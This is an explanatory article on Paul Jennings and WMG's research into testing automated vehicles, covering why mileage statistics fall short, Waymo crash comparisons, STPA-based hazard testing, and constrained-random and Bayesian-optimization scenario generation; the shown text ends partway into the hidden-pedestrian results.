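# Paul Jennings on the science of testing and scenario generation for automated vehicles

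## Why road mileage alone cannot show that an automated vehicle is safe

Paul Jennings is a professor at WMG, the engineering and manufacturing department of the University of Warwick in England, who works on how to test self-driving vehicles. James (2020), in *Five week focus on Education*, interviewed him as head of WMG's Intelligent Vehicles research directorate and interim director of research. In May 2022, the University of Warwick's *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies* still named him as the leader of WMG's research on autonomous vehicle safety.

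Jennings's work on testing automated vehicles stems from a doubt about the most natural test of a self-driving car, which is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. Between 2015 and 2024 he co-wrote several papers on other ways to test these vehicles, often with Siddartha Khastgir, WMG's head of verification and validation, as first author. Some describe a driving simulator and ways of generating tests for it. Others describe hazard-based testing, which starts from the ways a vehicle could cause harm and uses tests designed to provoke them. According to the University of Warwick, 13 national and international standards draw on WMG's work, including ISO 22737, for automated driving at low speed.

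### A pedestrian behind parked cars

An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) helps a human driver, for example by braking automatically in an emergency, but the driver stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions, which cover roads, speeds, weather and traffic, make up its operational design domain. Driverless taxis are at Level 4 on the scale from SAE, a standards body, which means the system needs no human to take over within that domain.

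Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a row of parked cars. An ADAS can brake as a backup for the driver, who should be watching the road, but with an ADS nobody else is going to brake. *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, which Jennings co-wrote with Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues, uses this situation to show how testers turn a general concern into a test they can run. The concern, or use case, is that the car must slow for a pedestrian it cannot yet detect. A test scenario fixes the positions of the parked cars and the pedestrian's starting point, but lets the speeds and the pedestrian's angle vary. A test case fixes every value, such as a car at 15 km/h and a pedestrian crossing at a right angle at 5 km/h. The pass criterion here is that the two do not collide. One scenario contains a vast number of test cases, and a car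 may pass nearly all of them and still fail a few.

WMG divides the whole job of testing into five stages:

1. **Create:** identify the test scenarios.
2. **Format:** write them in a form that suits the people and the simulators that will use them.
3. **Store:** keep them in a central database that others can draw on and add to.
4. **Execute:** run them in suitable environments.
5. **Use:** bring the results into the evaluation of safety.

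The list does not include distance driven. On the same page, the University of Warwick says that approving these vehicles is a challenge "that cannot be solved through distance driven alone". Jennings, quoted there, wants regulation that leaves room for commercial innovation "whilst crucially preventing the introduction of unsafe technologies". To prevent their introduction, a regulator needs evidence about a car's safety before it is on the road.

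### How many miles

The usual source for the claim about distance is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They used the 2013 rates for American drivers as their benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They then calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show with statistical confidence that it matched or beat those rates.

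Take the easiest case, a car that never kills anyone during the test. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would produce a clean record that long only 5% of the time, a tester who sees such a record can claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than the human one. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

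n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The shortcut of dividing 3 by the fatality rate per mile, F, works because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for a tiny F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

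All of that driving would show only that the car is probably no worse than the average human. Showing that it is better takes far longer. Write H for the human rate and A for the improvement, so that A = 0.2 means 20% fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock's formula then comes to:

n = (1 − A) × H × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (A × H)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring a car better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a car that is better. Detecting a 20% reduction in deaths then takes 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100-car fleet. Over that distance human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99, and counts that large are needed to distinguish a 20% difference from chance. Leaving out the 0.842 gives 5 billion miles, a figure that is also quoted, but a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.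 For a car that is 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance needed shrinks in proportion. With 77 people injured per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement, which the 100 cars could drive in a little over seven years. For reported crashes of any kind, it gives 65 million miles.

The 11 billion miles figure depends a little on which year's human fatality rate is used, and much more on how safe the car is. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the human rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, and using the top of that range would cut the distance by about a fifth. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND and two car-industry models had relied on the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, which is inaccurate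 for small numbers of crashes. The objection has little effect on the 11 billion, since 99 expected deaths are enough for the approximation, and none on the 275 million, which does not use it. It matters when a car is so safe that only a handful of deaths would occur. Using the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of confirming that a car prevents four deaths in five. The 11 billion miles often cited in the WMG papers is therefore the distance needed to prove a modest improvement. Proving a large one takes about a twentieth of that distance, though 100 cars would still need 26 years to drive it.

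There is also a dispute about who should carry the burden of proof. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post, argues that the aim is to decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, which is easier than proving it better. Society already treats teenagers this way, licensing them after a basic test on the presumption that they will drive like other teenagers. Kalra and Paddock also allow for this approach, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. By their formula, if a car is truly 20% safer than human drivers, showing only that it is no more than 20% worse doubles the gap to detect. This cuts the distance to a quarter of what proving it better would take, but that is still about 2.8 billion miles. A new ADS also lacks the presumption given to teenagers, because there is no population of similar drivers with a known record.

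If anything, RAND's calculations underestimate the miles needed. RAND treated the human rate as known exactly, but many crashes go unreported and the rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

### Which miles

These calculations also count every mile equally, which is valid only if the test miles are representative of the miles the car will later drive. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, a manuscript from the University of Warwick, gives the extreme example of a car driven for 11 billion miles on a sunny, clear, straight road. Those miles would be a poor basis for claims about rain or heavy traffic, even if both were within the car's operational design domain. The manuscript proposes judging test miles by whether they are "smart miles", which put the car and its driver into situations where a hazard analysis suggests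 that things could go wrong.

The RAND figures assume cars that can drive anywhere a human can, but real fleets drive in the cities and weather that their owners choose. Their miles are therefore a skewed sample of driving conditions, and a mileage total does not show the skew.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also object that even 11 billion miles would not cover "unknown unknowns", the situations that nobody is aware of, or "black swans", extremely improbable events that do great damage. Arithmetic partly supports this, since an event that occurs on average once in 11 billion miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of that length.

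A long and representative driving record includes harm from causes that nobody foresaw, which no list of scenarios can do. If 11 billion ordinary miles end with 99 deaths, that count covers all causes, and a danger that never appeared in those miles cannot add much to the average. The record cannot rule out an event that is both very rare and far worse than a normal crash, such as a software fault that strikes a whole fleet on the same day, and it does not account for changes in the roads after the counting stops. Smart miles, in which testers pick hard situations on purpose, have a different limitation. A failure in one run out of fifty cannot be converted into a rate per mile unless someone also knows how often such situations arise.

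### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the best-known fleet was Google's 55 cars, which drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes between 2009 and 2015. Those miles were too few to compare the fleet's injuries with those of human drivers, let alone deaths. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road, weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

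| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Crash with any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The bottom row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The human injury rate in the table is nearly five times RAND's 77 per 100 million miles, mainly because it is a different measure, which counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets and allows for unreported crashes.

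The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million of these miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study by the same group, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes, found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The estimate has barely changed since then, although the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

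Researchers outside the company reach a similar result with a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers. Operators of automated vehicles must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the written accounts and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They reviewed 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

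IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports that its injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than that of human drivers. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo raises its human benchmark to account for riskier districts. But they show that the result can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, even with tens of millions of miles of data.

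Mileage has shown that, on surface streets in these cities, this fleet has far fewer injury and serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. No reasonable choice of benchmark would explain the difference between 3 serious crashes and 58. Mileage has not yet shown whether the fleet also causes fewer deaths. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just approach 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and says that it lacks the miles to find a significant difference. It also has too few freeway miles for a comparison there, and none of its cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the vehicles they studied.

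The software also changes over time. Waymo pools the crashes from all its driverless miles, across successive versions of software and hardware, because splitting them up would leave too few in each group to compare. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of the service as a whole, but each new version starts with no miles of its own. The earlier record is evidence of the new version's safety only to the extent that it drives like its predecessors, and testers have to check that by other means.

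### Before the decision and after it

All the driverless miles were driven after somebody had decided to release the cars. Kalra (2016) recognized this difficulty early in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noting that 100 cars would take more than 12 years to drive 275 million miles, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks, and so "widespread deployment will be the true test". A fleet big enough to produce the evidence quickly is already in service, and passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the data is collected. Waymo's good record now does not prove that releasing its cars was a sound decision given what people knew at the time, and it is of little use to another company's regulator.

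One counterargument is that delaying automated cars can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites later RAND modelling in which releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good reason not to demand 11 billion miles of driving before release. But the modelling assumes a car that is already at least slightly safer than human drivers, so regulators still need evidence that a given car meets that condition. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as results arrive. This approach limits how many people an unsafe car can hurt, though even a pilot needs some grounds for starting.

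Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough beforehand, using a safety case (a structured argument with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains) rather than its crash statistics. For deaths, where its mileage falls short, it points to a simulation study. Researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The researchers chose these crashes as test scenarios because people had died in them, and running them took no road miles.

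## Choosing what to test: expert interviews and hazard analysis

Crash records like those from Chandler cover only what has already gone wrong, nearly always with a human driving. A driverless car can fail in ways that no human driver does, so somebody has to decide what else to test. For *The Science of Testing* (2018), Khastgir, Birrell, Jennings and a fourth author interviewed 18 experts to learn how the industry approaches that decision.

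Each expert had more than ten years' experience of testing and developing automotive systems. They worked across the supply chain in the United States, Sweden, Germany, India, the UK and Japan (Khastgir, 2021, *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System*). The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone answered the same six guiding questions, three on test methods and three on test scenarios, but the interviewer could follow up. The researchers transcribed the interviews and coded them by labelling the ideas in the transcripts, then grouping the labels into categories.

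The experts' biggest difficulties with test methods were defining pass and fail, and getting complete and consistent requirements. These problems are connected, because a tester who checks a car against its specification also takes the pass criterion from it. If the specification requires the car to brake for pedestrians but doesn't state how soon, the tester cannot say whether a run in which the car brakes late is a pass. If it leaves out pedestrians hidden by parked cars, the tester has no reason to test that case. The industry has not solved this since. *Test Case Specification Techniques and System Testing Tools in the Automotive Industry* (2025), a literature review from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, still includes "requirements uplift" among its recommendations.

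The experts thought that a good scenario tests a safety goal and the ways a system may fail. In the car industry, a safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as never braking hard without cause, that follows from a hazard.

### Requirements-based and hazard-based testing

From these answers Khastgir and colleagues proposed two types of testing. Requirements-based testing, the traditional type, checks whether a system does what its specification says. Hazard-based testing, which sets out to provoke harm, has three steps:

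1. Identify the hazards.
2. Create test scenarios for them.
3. Set pass criteria for those scenarios.

In the example of the pedestrian behind the parked cars, a requirements-based tester would place the pedestrian at a specified distance and check that the car stops. A hazard-based tester would ask what could prevent the car from stopping, such as late sensor data or software that mistakes the pedestrian for part of a parked van, and write a separate scenario for each cause.

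Hazard-based testing was also used to inform drivers, not only to approve vehicles. Khastgir's doctoral thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers' trust*, uses it to find a system's limitations so that drivers can learn about them and trust the system neither too much nor too little.

The method can only produce scenarios for hazards identified in its first step. The WMG researchers considered several ways of finding hazards and chose Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

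### How STPA finds a hazard

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STPA, and the standard guide is the *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018). STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback. It uses the feedback to build a process model, which represents the state of the process, and chooses its next command based on that model. The STPA term for the contents of the process model is "beliefs", even when the controller is a computer.

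A controller with a wrong model of the system can cause an accident even when every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors signalled a touchdown, so the computer's process model showed the craft on the ground, and the computer shut down the engines. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers. The sensors were sensitive by design, and the software requirements did not mention the false signals. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999.

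Khastgir illustrates the method with a pod, a low-speed electric Level 4 shuttle that has a limited operational design domain and a remote dispatcher.

**Step 1** lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The pod's losses are a collision or damage to the vehicle, death or serious injury, an incomplete journey, and a journey that takes too long. Its five hazards include not keeping a safe distance from nearby objects, and exposing passengers to dangers such as fire or a closing door. If delay were not counted as a loss, a pod could do well in the analysis even if it often stopped unnecessarily.

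**Step 2** is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between parts of the system. In the pod, software called the local path planner issues the braking commands.

**Step 3** looks for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
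- It gives a command that is unsafe.
- It gives a command too early or too late.
- It stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

For the pod's brakes, it is an unsafe control action if the planner does not brake when it has a valid path, the pod is moving and there is an obstacle in front. It is another if the planner brakes only after a collision has become unavoidable. The description has to include the context because not braking is safe on an empty road. The 12 control actions gave 70 unsafe ones, rather than 48 (four for each), because the same kind of error can be dangerous in several contexts.

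**Step 4** is to find out why a controller would do this. The planner does not brake because its process model shows no obstacle in the pod's path. The model shows none because the obstacle classifier, the software that picks out objects in the sensor data, has not reported the obstacle. One possible cause is that all the sensor feeds are late.

The pod has a safeguard against bad sensor data, a covariance error that rises when the feeds disagree. If one feed lags behind the rest, the error should rise. If they all lag together, their data is out of date but consistent, so the error stays low. A pod travelling at 15 km/h covers about two metres in half a second, so a delay that long would put it two metres closer to an obstacle than its data indicates. Testing the accuracy of each sensor separately could easily miss the problem, because each reading was correct when the sensor took it and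 the consistency check works as designed.

### From the false belief to a test

STPA normally ends with a set of causes and the safety requirements that follow from them. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) uses STPA to test software, with rules for translating dangerous combinations of process model values into scenarios. In 2021, Khastgir, Brewerton, Thomas and Jennings published an extension for driving that adds a fifth step. The tester takes a road layout and other road users from a library that fits the operational design domain, and the rest of the scenario from the analysis.

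| Result of the analysis | In the pod example | What it becomes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the unsafe control action | The pod is moving and there is an obstacle in front | Parameters: speed of the pod, position of the obstacle |
| Cause | All sensor feeds are late | Parameters: length of the delay, type of feed |
| False belief | There is no obstacle in the pod's path | Pass criterion: the planner's model contains the obstacle |
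| Reason for the belief | The classifier does not report the obstacle | Pass criterion: the classifier reports it |

It is useful to vary the type of feed that is delayed. A tester can delay the camera alone, then every sensor at once, to see whether the pod copes when one feed is late but not when all of them are.

To pass the test, the pod's planner must have the obstacle in its model, which is the opposite of the false belief. If it does, that belief cannot be the reason the pod fails to brake. This partly answers the experts' complaint about pass criteria, because the tester no longer needs a specification that happens to cover the case. The criterion is also stricter than requiring no collision. If the model omits a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, the pod fails the test even though it hits nobody.

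However, the negation does not include a deadline. A planner that correctly registers the obstacle from one metre away leaves the pod no room to stop, so the tester has to add a distance or time from another source, such as the pod's braking performance. The tester also needs to read the planner's model. That is possible in a pod with a separate classifier that lists obstacles, but a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may contain no such list. A pass rules out only one cause of the failure. The planner might register the obstacle and still not brake because its model wrongly shows the pod as already stationary.

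Following up the different routes makes the numbers grow quickly. The 70 unsafe control actions led to 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios.

### When the controller is a person

STPA can also treat a human as a controller, with a mental model in place of a process model. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* applies this to a prototype Level 4 vehicle with a safety driver, who can take over if needed. In one unsafe control action, the ADS is off and the driver does not brake when entering a road with a lower speed limit. The driver wrongly believes that the ADS is on and will slow the car, because the status light on the dashboard incorrectly shows that it is on.

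In the test, the car is travelling at 50 mph, 50 metres from a 30 mph sign, so the driver has a little over two seconds before reaching it. The tester injects code that lights the indicator even though the ADS is off. The manuscript calls this the "stimulating point", the action that sets off the cause under study. No other vehicle may follow closely, because a driver worried about being hit from behind might hold off braking for that reason instead.

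To pass, the driver must believe neither that the ADS is on nor that the indicator is correct. These criteria are harder to apply than the pod's because the tester cannot observe a driver's mental model directly, and must infer it from whether the driver brakes or ask afterwards. It is also odd to require a driver to distrust a dashboard light that gives no sign of a fault. A driver who fails has behaved reasonably, so the sensible response would be to make the display more reliable or add a second cue. The test is better suited to finding weak points in the design than to judging drivers.

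The project produced 635 scenarios of this kind. Of these, 276 concerned the brake pedal, 124 the steering wheel, 85 the accelerator, 77 the parking brake, and 73 switching the ADS on or off.

### The case for STPA over older methods

Two older methods are more common in industry. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts identify how each component could fail and what would follow.

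*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* criticizes fault trees and similar methods for treating a complex system as a collection of independent components with linear relationships. In a system with feedback loops, causes depend on one another. INCOSE makes a related argument about FMEA, that reliability is different from safety. An unreliable component may endanger no one, and a system can be dangerous even though no component has failed. The spacecraft is an example of such a system, and the pod is close to one. The WMG researchers also preferred STPA because engineers can apply it early in development and because it includes human operators. Khastgir adds that, in the literature they reviewed, STPA gave the most exhaustive list of hazards that arise from interactions.

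John Thomas co-wrote both the handbook and the 2021 extension, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the three methods at the University of Stuttgart. They trained 21 students and divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or an aircraft collision warning system. The groups had two hours per session to write safety requirements for the software.

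| Average per session | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the top row are statistically significant but easy to overinterpret. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure recall, which normally means the share of everything there was to find. Here the three figures add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of one pooled list in which a requirement found by two groups is counted twice. In that case, they show only that the STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists and almost twice as long as the fault tree lists. The STPA groups also worked 23% longer than the FMEA groups, which could explain much of the gap between those two methods. Working time explains much less of the gap between STPA and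 fault trees.

The row on types of requirement, such as those about missing input or wrong output, is more informative about what analysts overlook. On average, the STPA groups missed 30% of the types found across the methods. The participants were students with two hours of training in each method, and professionals might do better. But the result fits the worry about hazard-based testing that an analyst can follow the method and still miss a hazard.

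*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the fourth step. Its goals include helping new practitioners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to check whether the scenarios are complete. It should also make the results depend less on who does the analysis. However, a review of step 4 can only be as complete as the diagram from step 2. If the analyst leaves out a link between two parts of the pod, the analysis will include no unsafe control actions involving that link, and the gap won't be visible in the finished analysis. Khastgir's thesis also includes rules meant to make risk ratings more reliable. These rules help testers rank the hazards they have found, but they don't identify new ones.

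### Comparison with practice in Swedish companies

The 2018 interviews show what experienced engineers think a good scenario is, but not whether hazard-based tests find more faults than requirements-based tests. Testing that would mean running both sets on the same vehicle with the same budget and counting the faults each one caught, preferably including some that another team had planted. Even large sets of tests, such as the pod's 3,000 scenarios and the safety driver's 635, can miss faults.

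In 2022, Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden, including four vehicle makers, for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). They found that test teams still choose most scenarios by hand. An interviewee at one vehicle maker described a procedure very close to hazard-based testing, in which experts list the known weaknesses of a function, the conditions that trigger them and the criteria for acceptance. So the three proposed steps were familiar to at least some of the industry, though the interviews do not show that the companies took them from WMG.

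The interviewees also knew the limits of relying on experts. One said that the approach gives a good foundation but "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". Another pointed out that experts differ in experience and in how they perceive risk. STPA makes expert judgement more systematic but still depends on it.

Two of them disagreed about vehicles with a restricted operational design domain, such as the pod. One thought that experts might be enough there, since they could recognize most of the critical scenarios and give the vehicle a safe fallback for the others. The other considered it highly unlikely that anyone could know every hazardous event even in a restricted domain, and mentioned the accidents that flying wheels cause every year. STPA partly addresses this problem, because the pod's unsafe control action refers only to "an obstacle in front", which includes a loose wheel. But a tester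 still has to decide which obstacles to put in front of the pod, and a classifier that recognizes pedestrians and cars may not recognize a wheel.

The strongest argument for hazard analysis in the Swedish interviews came from two interviewees, who noted that an operational design domain does not include component failures, so tests that vary only the domain's conditions leave them out. The delay in the pod's sensor feeds is a test parameter that represents such a failure, and it came from asking why the planner would not brake.

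Song and colleagues also report that assessment criteria are hard to define. The difficulty mostly concerns whether the scenarios are realistic, whether they are relevant to the system, and how likely they are, while the 2018 finding was about pass and fail. Negating a false belief does not help with any of these. For example, STPA can be used to identify that a shared delay could stop the pod from braking, but not to estimate how often all the feeds are late together.

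The study concludes that no single approach is enough and recommends combining expert knowledge with driving data and computer search. Driving data can reveal triggers that no analyst listed. For automatic emergency braking, one vehicle maker collected data from hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, searched it for events such as full braking for no reason, and used their triggers as new tests.

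Several interviewees warned against testing only the dangerous cases, which supports keeping requirements-based testing alongside hazard-based testing. At one company, the balance depends on how mature the system is. Early in development, the system may fail even the simplest scenarios, so testers concentrate on critical scenarios only once it can handle most of the common ones.

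## Generating test runs: constrained randomization and guided search

A scenario from a hazard analysis or an expert's list still leaves some values unspecified, and there are too many combinations to run them all. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a T-junction where two cars could meet in 12 ways. They added eight weather and road conditions, such as fog density and road friction, with six levels each. That makes about 20 million combinations (12 × 6⁸). Each run took about a minute and a half on their computer, so running them all would have taken 57 years.

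Testers can therefore run only a tiny sample, and what they find depends on how they choose it. Jennings and his co-authors have tried drawing values at random within rules, using the result of each run to choose the next, and deriving scenarios from traffic law.

### Random draws within rules

The random tests used WMG's 3xD driving simulator, which Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues introduced in *Identifying a gap in existing validation methodologies for intelligent automotive systems* (2015). Researchers put a real car inside a 360-degree screen with eight projectors and connect it to the simulated world, according to an article from Unreal Engine, a 3D graphics platform. According to the University of Warwick's *Test environment*, the simulator can reproduce changing light, communications interference and unexpected events. It can also repeat them exactly, so testers can rerun a random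 test that the car failed, which is difficult on a road.

In *Test Scenario Generation for Driving Simulators Using Constrained Randomization Technique*, Khastgir, Dhadyalla and colleagues (2017) connected the simulator to Vitaq, a test tool from Vertizan. Vitaq uses constrained randomization: it draws values at random within rules that exclude impossible or irrelevant combinations. For the pedestrian behind parked cars, a rule could stop the tool from placing the pedestrian's starting point inside one of the cars.

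The randomization has two levels. Scenario randomization creates the base scenario, which consists of the paths vehicles may take, the environment and the traffic. Test-case randomization then sets the remaining values during the run, through a live network link between the simulator and Vitaq. In the pedestrian example, the first level might produce a wet street with a van approaching, and the second might set the pedestrian's walking speed.

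Khastgir and colleagues generated 150 scenarios with 20 test cases each, and ran all 3,000 to look for corner cases in which a system may fail. The paper's abstract gives no failure counts and no comparison with another way of choosing tests, so the runs are evidence that the set-up can generate and execute tests on that scale, but not that it is good at finding faults.

Constrained randomization comes from chip design, and Khastgir and colleagues cite two works on testing chips, from 1999 and 2005. Antmicro's *Introducing constrained randomization in Verilator* (2024) explains why chip designers use it. A processor can receive too many combinations of signals to test them all, and engineers easily overlook corner cases. Purely random values would reach some of those cases but waste many runs on uninteresting ones.

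According to Design & Reuse's *Measurable Verification Methodology for Highly Configurable IP Cores*, one of the biggest advantages of constrained randomization is that it produces situations nobody thought of when writing the test plan. The paper also describes the technique as "like shooting in the dark" unless engineers measure which inputs their tests have exercised.

### What 3,000 runs can find

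An illustrative calculation shows how much the two-level design matters. Suppose that 0.1% of all possible test cases fail, and that a tester draws 3,000 of them independently. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But the 3,000 runs were not independent, because each group of 20 shared a scenario. Suppose instead that failure depends only on the scenario, and that 0.1% of scenarios fail. All 20 test cases in a scenario then give the same result, so the tester has really made only 150 draws:

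1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

The expected number of failed runs is three in both cases, but in the second case the failures come in blocks of 20, so most testers would see none.

Real systems probably fall in between. If 1% of scenarios contain a fault and 10% of the test cases in those scenarios trigger it, 0.1% of all test cases still fail, and the chance of finding a failure is about 73%. Running one test case from each of 3,000 scenarios would bring that chance back to 95%, but testers would learn little about any single scenario.

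None of these figures apply if the rules exclude the scenarios in which the vehicle would fail. For example, limiting pedestrians to walking pace reduces the number of runs needed, but the runs will then never include a running child.

### Learning from each run

Random generation does not use the results of earlier runs. If a car misses a pedestrian by half a metre, a slightly faster pedestrian is an obvious next test, but a random generator is no more likely to choose it than before. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, a team from WMG and the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, used Bayesian optimization to choose new tests automatically from earlier results. They took the open parameters and the pass criterion from an STPA analysis. Their method treats the car as a black box, so it needs only the inputs and outcome of each run, not access to the car's software.

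A search of this kind needs more than a pass or a fail, because it has to know how close each run came to failing. The pass criterion therefore has to become a number that is negative on failure. The paper illustrates this with a rule that a car must drive below 10 km/h when its fuel is below 20%. The car obeys the rule if it has at least 20% fuel or is driving below 10 km/h, so the score is the larger of two numbers:

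score = max(fuel − 0.2, 10 − speed)

The score is negative only if both parts are negative, which happens when the car is low on fuel and driving too fast.

| Fuel | Speed | Fuel − 0.2 | 10 − speed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 km/h | 0.3 | −20 | 0.3 | Pass |
| 10% | 5 km/h | −0.1 | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| 10% | 30 km/h | −0.1 | −20 | −0.1 | Fail |
| 0% | 50 km/h | −0.2 | −40 | −0.2 | Fail |

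Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe an empty tank at 50 km/h as the worst violation. By their formula, however, an empty tank at 11 km/h also scores −0.2, because the fuel part is so much smaller than the speed part that it determines the score. A search using this score would therefore not favor 50 km/h over 11 km/h. Dividing each part by its largest possible violation (0.2 for fuel and 40 for speed) would fix this. Testers need to make similar choices whenever a criterion combines different units.

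The search then looks for the lowest score:

1. Run a few test cases in the simulator and record their scores.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every combination not yet tried. It assumes that similar combinations have similar scores.
3. For each untried combination, calculate the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the lowest score so far.
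4. Run the combination with the highest expected improvement, add the result to the data and repeat.

Expected improvement can be high where the model predicts a low score or where its prediction is very uncertain. The search therefore divides its runs between areas that look dangerous and areas where little is known. It stops when the car violates the criterion or time runs out.

### Finding more than one kind of failure

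Ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for a single lowest point, but a car may fail for fast pedestrians and, separately, for slow ones. Gangopadhyay and colleagues extended the method so that it removes each failure region from the search after finding it.

They demonstrate it on a sine wave that dips below zero three times between 0 and 5,000, with its lowest points at 1,200, 2,800 and 4,400. The search first finds the dip at 1,200, then looks for the nearest point on either side where the score is zero, since these points separate failing from passing. It squares the score so that the zeros become the lowest points and the same search method can find them. They are at 800 and 1,600, so the algorithm removes everything between them and searches again from 0 to 800 and from 1,600 to 5,000.

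With several parameters, the algorithm looks for the zeros along each one and removes a box from the search space. It found all 512 minima of a mathematical test function with ten parameters. However, a box only roughly fits a failure region, so its corners may contain a different failure that the search will then miss.

The paper also proves that the method converges, but the proof assumes a smooth, continuous score, which a driving system may not produce. For example, if a small change in the light stops the classifier from recognizing a pedestrian, the score may jump from a comfortable pass to a collision, and results from similar test runs would be little help in predicting the jump.

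### Results for the hidden pedestrian

The researchers applied the method to the pedestrian behind parked cars, in a commercial simulator called IPG CarMaker. They varied four values:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 40 to 60 km/h |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 5 to 20 km/h |
| Crossing angle | 0° to 10° |
| Braking after the stop command | 3 to 6 m/s² |

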